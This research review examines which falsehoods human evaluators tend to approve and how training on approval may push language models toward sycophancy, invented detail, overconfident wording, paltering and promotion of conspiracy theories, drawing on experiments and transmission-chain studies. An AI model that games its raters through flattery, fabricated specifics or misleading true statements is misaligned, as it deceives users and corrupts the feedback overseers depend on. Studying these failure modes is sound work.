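To evaluate an argument, a reader has to decide whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises are true. Mercier's logic puzzles require only the first, because everything the reader needs is on the page. Most factual answers also depend on premises from outside the text. In Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluator accepted the open-access answer even though it relied on false premises and its conclusion did not follow from them.

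An evaluator with three minutes is more likely to catch a gap in the reasoning than to trace a figure to its source. A false answer with reasons should therefore win more approval than the same answer without them, as long as its flaws are hidden. A visibly bad argument could hurt the answer more than having no argument. As optimization pressure increases, errors should become rarer in the steps evaluators can follow and more common in the premises they cannot check.

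Some evidence supports the first part of this prediction. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify data that an AI system had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let people decide quickly, but made them less likely to detect errors. Participants judged whether information was correct and did not choose between answers, so the size of any effect on preferences is still unknown.

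### Competence

People normally judge a speaker's competence from evidence outside the message, such as a job, a qualification or a successful computer repair. An evaluator who sees a single answer has only the text. Magnus points out that style is a reasonable guide to a human writer's competence, because people who learn to write like physicists usually pick up some physics. But a language model can write like a physicist without knowing the physics.

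An expert style favours false answers only when the true answer gives a writer less detail to offer. Suppose a user asks how many people lived in a village in 1340, and no record survives. The true answer is that nobody knows. A false answer can give a figure of 412, name a tax register and explain how historians adjusted the count for children. Each detail makes the source look better informed, and the evaluator cannot readily check any of them. Competence checking therefore predicts that invented detail will grow fastest on questions whose true answer is vague, uncertain or short.

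References to unnamed authorities should benefit in the same way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed conversations with ChatGPT and three other assistants. Of 368,644 answers that contained something checkable and received a relevant reply, 31.9% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases and otherwise carried on.

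However, users generally questioned and disputed answers that invoked an authority more than other answers, contrary to a simple version of the prediction. The comparison was observational, and contentious subjects may attract both citations and objections. Users may also have checked some answers elsewhere without mentioning it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a show of authority always makes people less vigilant.

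### Shared interests

A buyer discounts a salesperson's compliments because the salesperson wants to close the sale. A chatbot has no commission to earn, and any interest its developer has in keeping users happy is not visible in its answers. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who consider human advisers biased or unreliable may turn to AI because it seems neutral or more competent. If so, checking for motives would fail to protect people from a chatbot's flattery, and their suspicion of human sources would give them a reason to trust the chatbot more.

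On this account, the falsehoods that spread should be those that would seem self-serving if a person said them. Unearned praise is the clearest case, followed by assurances that the user was right in a quarrel or has a promising business plan. Falsehoods that reveal a motive, such as exaggerated praise for the developer's own products, should spread less. The effect should also be weaker with paid annotators, who gain nothing from a compliment addressed to someone else. If flattery worked equally well on users and annotators, its appeal would have to come from something other than a failure to suspect motives, such as a general liking for a warm tone.

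### Past record

Mercier notes that people who deal with each other repeatedly tend to qualify their claims, because a confident mistake damages their credibility. This incentive weakens when fewer mistakes are discovered. Suppose a speaker gains one unit of trust by sounding certain, loses ten if caught in a confident error, and has a 30% chance of being wrong. If half of all errors are discovered, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 units, which exceeds the gain, so the speaker is better off being cautious. If only one error in twenty is discovered, the expected loss falls to 0.15 units, and sounding certain becomes the better choice.

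Training on single ratings resembles the second case. The evaluator scores the answer before the outcome is known, and an error discovered a month later does not usually change the score. Unwarranted certainty should therefore grow, though much less in computer code that the evaluator can run immediately than in forecasts, long-term advice and other claims that only time can refute. Truth-default theory also predicts that evaluators will be worst at detecting lies in such claims, because people usually discover lies through later evidence, which comes too late to affect the rating.

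Evaluators could build their own record of a model's accuracy by testing it on subjects they know. Magnus calls this calibration and says it works with people because it would be a coincidence if a source's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. In 2023, he found that ChatGPT could answer well about a well-known argument without being reliable on an obscure thesis related to it. Models have improved much since then, but calibration is still difficult wherever accuracy varies sharply between neighbouring topics. A better record may make the remaining errors harder to catch, because it gives evaluators good reason to check less.

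Comparing answers is a partial substitute. If two answers disagree on a date, the evaluator learns without effort that at least one is wrong, but agreement proves little because both came from the same model. Sperber and colleagues similarly argue that wide agreement on a belief is good evidence only when people reached it independently.

### Maynard's hypothesis

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that these separate failures have a common cause. He calls fluency, helpfulness and apparent disinterest "honest non-signals" because the system really has these qualities, but they do not indicate what they would in a person. Someone who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, whereas a language model is equally fluent when it is wrong. People have learned to discount advertising slogans because they can see who profits and know that slogans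 take little effort to produce. A chatbot's prose also takes little effort to produce, but it looks as if it took a lot. Maynard adds that training on approval produces sycophancy without the signs of strategy that reveal a human flatterer. He also says that users may leave the checking to the chatbot by asking it whether to believe something.

Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has directly tested. The most striking evidence he cites is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, in which AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. But Mercier's theory could explain that result without assuming that the messages bypassed people's vigilance. He says mass persuasion fails partly because it has no room for good arguments. A chatbot has plenty of room for them, and people who change their minds because of sound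 arguments are using their defences properly. To support Maynard, a study would have to show that people become worse at separating true claims from false ones.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) comes nearer to doing so. Without extra signals about the evidence behind a text, users gave fluent fabrications an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. Showing that fluency was responsible would also require a comparison with less fluent versions of the same claims.

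A fuller test would take true and false answers to the same questions, write each in a smooth and a halting version, and randomly tell readers that a person or an AI system wrote it. If smoothness increases belief in false answers more than in true ones, fluency is a credulity weakness. Maynard's more distinctive claim holds only if the effect is larger when readers think the author is a machine. An effect of equal size would suggest that readers carry over a habit from human conversation. A smaller effect would suggest that they have already begun to discount machine fluency.

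Maynard expects the bypass to weaken when people have a warning, high stakes, expertise, feedback about errors or another source to compare. Paid annotators often have a warning and another source to compare, so his hypothesis implies that casual thumbs-up data will cause more trouble than careful comparisons. He leaves open whether people will learn to distrust fluent machines as they learned to distrust advertising. Researchers could test this by having two groups rate answers for several weeks and telling only one group, after each rating, which answers were false.

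## Laboratory experiments on what makes a falsehood believable

Theories of vigilance predict which falsehoods an evaluator will accept but give little indication of how large each effect is. Psychologists have measured many of these effects in the laboratory, usually by asking people how true a statement seems or how much they trust its source. They have less often asked people how good an answer is, which is closer to approval.

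### Telling truth from falsehood

People are poor at spotting lies unaided. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They accepted 61% of truths as true, but also 53% of lies. If one of these judges had to choose between a truth and a lie, and tossed a coin whenever both seemed honest or both seemed dishonest, the judge would choose the truth 54% of the time, so making the lie slightly more appealing would be enough to cancel the truth's advantage.

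These experiments typically used equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the implications of this design using Levine's truth-default theory. If the same rates held in training and nine answers in ten were correct, 88% of the answers a judge rejected would be correct.

People do much better with news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) analysed 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real news items, some true and some false. On a scale from 0 to 1, true items averaged 0.60 and false ones 0.36, before any weighting for sample size. In the full analysis, the difference was a Cohen's d of 1.12. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

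Participants also leaned towards doubt. They rated true items 0.40 below full belief and false items 0.36 above full disbelief. This bias was d = 0.32 in the weighted analysis, which fits Mercier's view that people reject truths more often than they accept falsehoods.

The result depends on which falsehoods researchers choose. Nearly all the studies took theirs from fact-checking sites. Three papers instead used headlines collected as news outlets published them, and their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing the headlines. A language model's errors probably resemble these headlines more, because nobody has picked them out for being notably false.

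Pfänder and Altay suggest that people are better at judging news than at detecting lies because false news has recognizable features, such as sensationalism, whereas the cues people use to detect lies are mostly unreliable. If training on approval removes the falsehoods that evaluators recognize, the evaluators' accuracy should fall from the level seen with news towards the level seen with lies.

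### Agreement and flattery

In 31 of the samples that Pfänder and Altay analysed, researchers had sorted the headlines by political slant. Participants distinguished true from false about equally well for headlines that fit their politics and headlines that went against them, but they rated the opposing headlines as less accurate, whether true or false. The measure of scepticism, which adds the changes for true and false items, differed by 0.78 between the two kinds of headline, or about 0.39 per headline.

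A false headline that fits the reader's beliefs therefore gains about 0.39 in believability relative to a true one that doesn't. Being true raised a headline's believability by about 1.12 in this research, so readers should still believe the unwelcome true headline more. In Bond and DePaulo's research on lies, though, truth raised believability by only about 0.40, so agreement with the reader's beliefs could cancel the whole advantage. Prior belief should therefore mislead evaluators most when they have little other evidence.

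A chatbot, unlike a headline, addresses the reader personally. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate AI answers about who was in the wrong in a quarrel. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where strangers judge such disputes. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. They read an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the forum users. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that either supported or criticized them.

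Participants rated the supportive answers higher for quality, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 0.46 in the real ones. Those who received support also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. Their belief that they were in the right, which they could not have settled by looking up a fact, increased even more. It rose by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined quarrels and by 1.03 in the real ones.

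The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery itself. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of being condemned. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so the supportive chatbot may sometimes have been right.

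One of the imagined-quarrel experiments also bears on Maynard's idea that machine-written text gets past defences that work against people. Cheng and colleagues showed participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. Participants rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality, but the label made no significant difference to how much supportive replies shifted their sense of being right. This suggests that flattery from a machine works much as flattery from a stranger does. It leaves open whether people would resist a flatterer with an obvious motive, since a stranger commenting on a quarrel has no more to gain than a chatbot.

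Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. Each of 200 participants used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction and 0.78 lower for respect. They rated the agreeable versions no better than the ordinary one.

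In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer to a factual question. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly agreeable one 9%. People did not reward agreement beyond the ordinary level, and that extra agreement came with a large loss of accuracy in these tests. If this holds generally, the reward for agreement rises sharply between a blunt assistant and an ordinary one, then levels off.

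The discussions were about opinions, so participants who disliked the accuracy-first version were not choosing a falsehood over a truth. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain could not tell which change had lowered the ratings.

People can recognize sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones (d = 2.32). Yet participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the supportive chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". The two findings are compatible if people seldom look for sycophancy until they are asked about it, as Levine's theory would predict.

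### Confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believe an answer more when it sounds sure. In the main experiment on wording, 179 participants read questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

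Each step up in stated confidence raised participants' estimates. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was above 100 for every step, where anything above 10 counts as strong evidence. Participants had little chance of checking the model's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge, their own answers were about as accurate as the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time.

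Readers had reason to take the wording seriously. Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, so that it sounded unsure when it was likely to be wrong, and there participants became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording does harm when a wrong answer sounds sure and a right one sounds hesitant, and training on approval can produce more such cases by rewarding confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

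*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared judgements of deception with 66 behavioural cues across 153 samples, and found that people strongly associated deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A truthful speaker who hesitates or fumbles an answer may therefore seem dishonest as well as ill-informed.

Confidence can make a speaker less credible once people discover an error. Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that a mistake in mock court testimony damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's, and the hesitant witness could end up more credible. In experiments published by Vullioud and colleagues in 2017, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser. They tended to follow the confident one, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. They lost less trust in an adviser they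 had followed for competence instead of confidence.

Participants in both sets of experiments learned of the mistake, whereas evaluators often finish a rating before any mistake is found. The experiments also measured belief and trust rather than approval, so the size of the effect on approval is uncertain.

### Length and detail

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations in the same experiment. Depending on the model, the long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Participants believed answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and believed answers with long explanations the most.

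The additional text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a participant rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the evidence leaned towards no real difference. In another experiment, which used the models' unaltered explanations, the figure was 59 or 60%, compared with about 75 to 78% for the models' own internal probabilities.

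A longer explanation therefore seems to make both right and wrong answers more believable. That alone would not favour falsehoods, but it would help an invented answer when the true one is short, as with the medieval village whose population nobody recorded.

In *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, Vrij and Baxter showed participants 20 videos of people telling the truth and 20 of people lying. Half the statements were elaborate descriptions and half were denials with little information. Participants tended to believe the descriptions and disbelieve the denials. But denials may arouse suspicion for reasons other than their length, since they usually answer an accusation.

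### Repetition and ease of reading

People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, a finding called the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

*Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports three studies in which participants judged new and repeated statements. In a condition of the first study where 30% of the statements were true, participants accepted 32% of unfamiliar falsehoods when they were new and 42% when they were repeated. In the other two studies, the rise was about 5 points. Knowledge lowered belief but did not remove the effect of repetition. Among falsehoods that the researchers classed as known, acceptance in the first study rose from 15% to 25%. Participants in that study were not paid for correct judgements, so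 they had little incentive to search their memories carefully.

Repetition helped unfamiliar truths as much as unfamiliar falsehoods, raising acceptance of the truths from 42% to 53%, so it did not make participants worse at telling the two apart. Among known statements, acceptance rose 4 points for truths and 10 points for falsehoods, which narrowed the difference between them.

An evaluator usually reads each answer only once, but a false answer can still restate its own conclusion, or repeat a claim from the user's prompt or a misconception the evaluator has heard for years. *Is it all about the feeling?* found that repetition had a stronger effect 10 minutes after the first exposure than a week after, so repeating a claim from the same conversation may make it more believable than repeating one from an earlier rating session. But an answer that corrects the user's error often repeats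 the error too, which would reduce any difference repetition makes between the two answers.

All these participants judged whether statements were true rather than rating answers. Repetition is also only an indirect test of easy prose, because familiarity may make a statement more believable in ways that good writing does not. The experiments make it plausible that fluent writing increases belief, but they don't show that it does so more for false answers than for true ones.

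### Warnings of danger

Ignoring a true warning may be fatal, while heeding a false one usually wastes only some time and effort. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that natural selection should therefore have made people more inclined to believe claims about dangers than claims about benefits. They compare this to a smoke detector, which is useful even though it sometimes reacts to burnt toast.

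Fessler and colleagues tested whether people find statements about dangers more believable than statements about benefits. They worded each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit. For example, one version might give the percentage of people an activity harms, and the other the percentage who enjoy it unharmed. Unpaid volunteers, who believed the items came from news reports, rated how true each one seemed on a seven-point scale. Among 202 participants, statements about dangers averaged 4.74 and statements about benefits 4.34. In a repeat with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. The reported effect sizes were d = 0.55 and 0.58, and no single statement was responsible for the differences.

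The effect on a single claim is probably weaker than those values of d suggest, because each participant's score was averaged over several statements, which removes much of the random variation. The effect may also extend beyond claims about danger. Fessler and colleagues cite studies by Hilbig, who found that German participants believed claims more when they were worded negatively. In one of his examples, given in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, people more readily believed that 61% of German women were unsatisfied with their appearance than that 39% were satisfied, though neither version is a warning.

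Since both wordings in these experiments described the same fact, participants never chose between a truth and a falsehood. *Do Human Assertions Really Adhere Strictly to Norms?* comes somewhat closer to testing that choice. Its participants decided whether an assertion was factual when the belief behind it was either reliable or unreliable. Threatening content multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 3 when the belief was reliable and by 13 when it was unreliable. The second figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 44, but it suggests that threat increases acceptance most for poorly supported claims.

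A similar choice arises when a user asks whether some food is safe. If it is, the true answer reassures and the false one warns, and the user may be more likely to believe the false one. But a user who believes a warning may still give it a low rating. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* describes people who preferred sources with a positive bias, and discusses the possibility that they did so because good news felt better.

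The appeal of warnings also varies between people. In the larger experiment by Fessler and colleagues, participants who saw the world as dangerous showed a stronger bias, but the relationship was weak. *Political Orientation Predicts Credulity Regarding Putative Hazards* links the bias to political views.

Fessler and colleagues also had coders classify 220 urban legends, and the coders identified dangers in them about three times as often as benefits. This is weaker evidence about belief, since people may keep telling a frightening story because it is memorable.

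### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

The experiments described so far mostly changed one feature of a message. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested entire arguments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI system instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

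The first study used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant for either version, so truth had no clear advantage on average. However, the largest changes were more often towards the truth. In the first study, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

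According to Mercier's theory, people should respond to good arguments, and these participants responded to arguments that looked good. Each conversation contained about 13 checkable claims relevant to the conspiracy theory. When the ordinary model argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues conclude that people can't verify so many claims during a conversation.

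In the third study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Belief rose by only 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, while its arguments against theories remained about as effective as before. The rise was smaller partly because the model stopped supporting the theory in some conversations. But the instruction also weakened the arguments that did support it, so being free to invent evidence had evidently made the model more persuasive.

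Accurate claims could still mislead. In each of the first three studies, belief rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims among those where the model argued for a conspiracy theory. The increases were 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The model appeared to be paltering, or misleading with literally true statements, usually by leaving something out. An evaluator who checked every sentence might find no errors and still accept a false conclusion.

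Participants' ratings give some evidence of what people approve of. In the first study, they rated the strength of arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 and arguments against them at 3.84. They also found the model more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and the second study gave similar results. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against one was also challenging their judgement. If so, the higher ratings are partly another example of people preferring agreement.

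The preference was not consistent, however. When the researchers pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the arguments against conspiracy theories scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on a combined rating. A false conclusion can therefore get higher ratings in some settings without having a general advantage.

In the fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. In the first study, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

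### The order these effects suggest

The experiments used different scales. To allow a rough comparison, the table gives the increase in each rating as a percentage of the distance from the bottom of its scale to the top.

| Comparison | What people rated | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant over an accuracy-first one (Naveed and Fain) | Satisfaction | 16% |
| Supporting the user in a quarrel over criticizing them (Cheng and colleagues) | Quality | 8–15% |
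| Unfamiliar falsehood repeated over new (*Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*) | Truth | 5–10% |
| Arguing for a conspiracy theory over arguing against it (Costello and colleagues, first study) | Strength of argument | 7% |
| Fact worded as a danger over the same fact worded as a benefit (Fessler and colleagues) | Truth | 7% |

Confident wording and length are missing because a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect and not its size.

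Agreement and flattery are the strongest candidates for what training on approval exploits first when users judge answers to their own questions. They produced the largest differences, which researchers measured in ratings of the answer or the assistant as well as in belief. Their lead may shrink once a model is as agreeable as an ordinary assistant.

When the evaluator has no stake in the question, training on approval seems more likely to produce confident wording and elaborate detail first, because they can accompany an answer on almost any subject and raise belief even in people who can't tell whether the answer is right. If evaluators begin checking individual claims, training should shift from invented details toward paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

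Training probably produces false warnings later. Framing a falsehood as a warning makes it only modestly more believable, many questions don't call for a warning, and a user who hoped for reassurance may rate one lower. Repetition is harder to place in this order because it also makes true statements more believable. It is more likely to strengthen popular misconceptions and errors already in the prompt than to produce a separate kind of falsehood.

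## Experiments on what people remember and pass on

People may believe a claim and still forget it or keep it to themselves. Psychologists use transmission chains, a laboratory version of the game of telephone, to study what people remember and repeat. The results matter for training on approval because retelling shaped much of the text used to train language models. Some of the preferences that shape retelling may also affect how evaluators judge answers.

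### How a chain works

In the standard design, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932, one person reads a short text and then writes it out from memory. Each later person reads only the previous person's version and does the same. Researchers count how many pieces of information from the original remain at each step. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that repetition can, in theory, amplify individual biases, so a preference too slight to notice in one person may be plain by the end of a chain.

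Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested negative, threatening and disgusting content, with 120 three-person chains for each. Half the chains began with a story containing the supposedly appealing detail and half with a neutral version. In one pair, a hospital outbreak spread either through contaminated faeces in the toilets or through people touching one another. Participants retold the story as if to a friend, and coders checked each retelling for about ten facts, such as the number of cases. People preserved more of the negative and threatening stories than of their neutral versions, but disgust made no significant difference.

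### What survives retelling

*Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reviews the evidence on five content biases, which are tendencies to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave a language model stories from the original experiments, and their paper, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, describes many of the details.

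*The sky is falling*, by Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on negative events. In 92 chains of four people, participants retold a story about a girl flying to Australia. Bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, survived the retellings better than good ones, such as the airline moving her to business class. Participants also increasingly gave a negative meaning to ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag. This second result is closer to the growth of a falsehood, because a chain could end with a theft that the original story never included. Making participants anxious did not strengthen the bias.

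In *The sky is falling* (2017), a discussion of the experiment on the site Cognition and Culture, Thomas Müller pointed out that the experiment had no neutral events for comparison, so good events might also have an advantage over dull ones. Piers Kelly suggested that people keep the problems because a story needs them, and that they might behave differently if they thought the story was true.

Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer tested whether people favor information about threats over other bad news. Participants read statements about a product and chose which to pass on, without having to remember any of them. For a running shoe, the statements included a warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles, a comment that the fabric might smell, and a description of how the maker customized the shoe. Participants preferred to pass on the threats. According to the abstract, reprinted by Marginal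 Revolution (2017), this preference persisted when the threats were very unlikely and also appeared when people chose which information to receive.

In a 2006 study by Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, people passed on more social information than comparable non-social information, and did so more accurately. They retained a story about a student's affair with a professor better than one about the same student oversleeping and missing a lecture.

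Details that fit a stereotype gain their advantage more slowly. In the story Kashima used in a 2000 experiment, a wife cooked for a dinner party, as the stereotype would suggest, but went out for drinks with friends beforehand. People early in the chains were better at recalling details that broke the stereotype, but the details that fitted it survived better over whole chains.

The fifth bias favours ideas that break a basic assumption about what kind of thing something is, such as a ghost that walks through walls. Barrett and Nyhof found in 2001 that people remembered these ideas better, both individually and when passing them along a chain. In a study by Norenzayan and colleagues, people best remembered lists in which only a minority of ideas were of this kind. In other experiments, such ideas had an advantage only when they contributed to a coherent story.

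### Choosing, remembering and passing on

Participants in a standard chain have to read and retell whatever they receive, but outside the laboratory people also choose what to read and what to repeat. Stubbersfield therefore sorts the evidence into three phases proposed by Eriksson and Coultas.

| Content | Choosing to receive it | Remembering it | Choosing to pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Draws attention and interest | Usually survives better | Depends on the audience |
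| Threatening | Draws attention | Survives well, but less well than social information | Results conflict |
| Social | No advantage over threats in the one direct test | Clear advantage | No advantage over threats in the one direct test |
| Fits a stereotype | No direct tests | Individuals often recall exceptions slightly better | Advantage when people mean to communicate |
| Slightly counterintuitive | Not reviewed | Advantage, depending on context | Not reviewed |

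*Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, by Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, provides the direct tests of social information, using urban legends in all three phases. Stories about relationships did better than stories about survival only when people had to remember them.

Acerbi's work shows a similar split for threats. He asked another 1,200 people whether they would share his stories, either with friends or anonymously. They were more willing to share the negative story than its neutral version, but the threatening story lost the advantage it had in retelling. Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues found in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (2018) that Americans more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories. According to Stubbersfield, the participants in that research preferred negative stories only when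 sharing with friends, perhaps because people are reluctant to give strangers bad news.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Blaine and Boyer, whose participants also chose what to pass on and still favoured threats. The task may explain the difference. Someone about to buy running shoes has a practical use for a warning about sprained ankles, but someone reading an outbreak story on social media may have no practical use for its warning.

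For stereotypes, why people retell a story seems to matter more than what they remember. Lyons and Kashima compared people recalling a story with people telling it to someone else, and only the second group favoured details that fitted the stereotype. Stubbersfield concludes that biases towards threats and negative emotion mainly affect what people notice and remember, while biases towards stereotypes and positive emotion mainly affect what they choose to communicate.

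### The same biases in ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran five preregistered experiments on the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which they call ChatGPT-3. In most of them, they asked it to summarize and shorten a story, leaving out information if necessary. They then repeated the request twice, each time giving it its previous summary. They ran five such chains per experiment and measured the share of each kind of information that survived.

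The model showed the human bias in every experiment. It kept threats at a rate 52 percentage points higher than other statements about a product. The difference was 32 points for social over non-social information, 12 for negative over positive events and 6 for details that fitted a gender stereotype. In a fifth experiment, which used invented creation myths, a mixture of negative, social and biologically counterintuitive details had an 8-point advantage. The model also gave most of the ambiguous events in the flight story a negative meaning.

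The large figure for threats should be read with some caution, because the product statements were meant to help a friend who was thinking of buying, and a good summary should mention sprained ankles. Reporting true bad news is misleading, and a form of paltering, when the summary drops the good news that would have balanced it. The ambiguous events are better evidence of a tendency towards falsehood, because the model added a meaning the text did not support.

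Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a user who asks for only one still gets nearly the full bias. ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas Kashima's human participants at first remembered the exceptions better. Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a model has no evolved memory or attention, so its biases must come from training text that people had already filtered. But OpenAI had also trained this version of ChatGPT with RLHF, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of the text from those of training on approval.

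### Newer models and longer chains

Later research suggests the bias towards bad news has weakened or reversed in some settings. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared plots by people and by GPT-4. Stories of steady decline made up 14.6% of the human plots but 1.3% of GPT-4's, while stories of steady rise made up 4.4% of the human plots and 13.0% of GPT-4's. The paper suggests RLHF as a possible cause. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists reviewed summaries that three small open models had written of people's life stories, and repeatedly commented that the models left out or glossed over painful events. One summary omitted a woman's long account of being molested as a child.

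In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found that the intended reader can make a large difference to whether a message keeps its emotion. They passed posts about a change of job through chains of 100 fresh copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. An anxious post was still recognizably anxious at the end of 96% of chains, and an angry one was still angry in 94%. They then asked the model to write the same message for a human reader. Only 27% of the anxious posts remained anxious and 59% of the angry ones remained angry. Most of the others became hopeful, which would have misled a reader about how the writer felt.

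Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training for helpfulness taught the model to be encouraging to people. They used one model and one post per emotion, with an AI judge to classify the results, and did not compare versions before and after that training. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did make such a comparison for two open models. They ran chains of 50 steps and fitted a straight line to the results:

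final value = a + s × starting value

If the same line keeps applying and s is between −1 and 1, texts approach a resting point of a / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. With a = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the resting point is 0.2, so a text that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.5, then to 0.35. The closer s is to 0, the stronger the pull toward the resting point.

Across the main experiments, rude and disrespectful language quickly fell to almost nothing. Looser instructions, such as to continue a text instead of rephrasing it, pulled texts more strongly toward a resting point. Post-training strengthened the pull away from rudeness but did not significantly move the resting point for positive tone. This is evidence that training on approval does not cause all of the cheerfulness, although a general tone score could miss a change in how a model handles anxiety or danger.

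Models don't always make text more positive. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common change when models summarized Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. Instructions can also affect the results. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to relay a message as accurately as possible may make its meaning look more stable than it would without that instruction.

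A more consistent finding is that models drop qualifications. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a news article about library repairs through their chains, and its hedges typically disappeared within a step or so, while the city's name always remained. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, overgeneralized medical findings more than human-written summaries of the same articles did. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studied how models change a claim's certainty when they rewrite it, and found that on one set of texts most of the distortion came from the first rewrite, as it had with ChatGPT's summaries.

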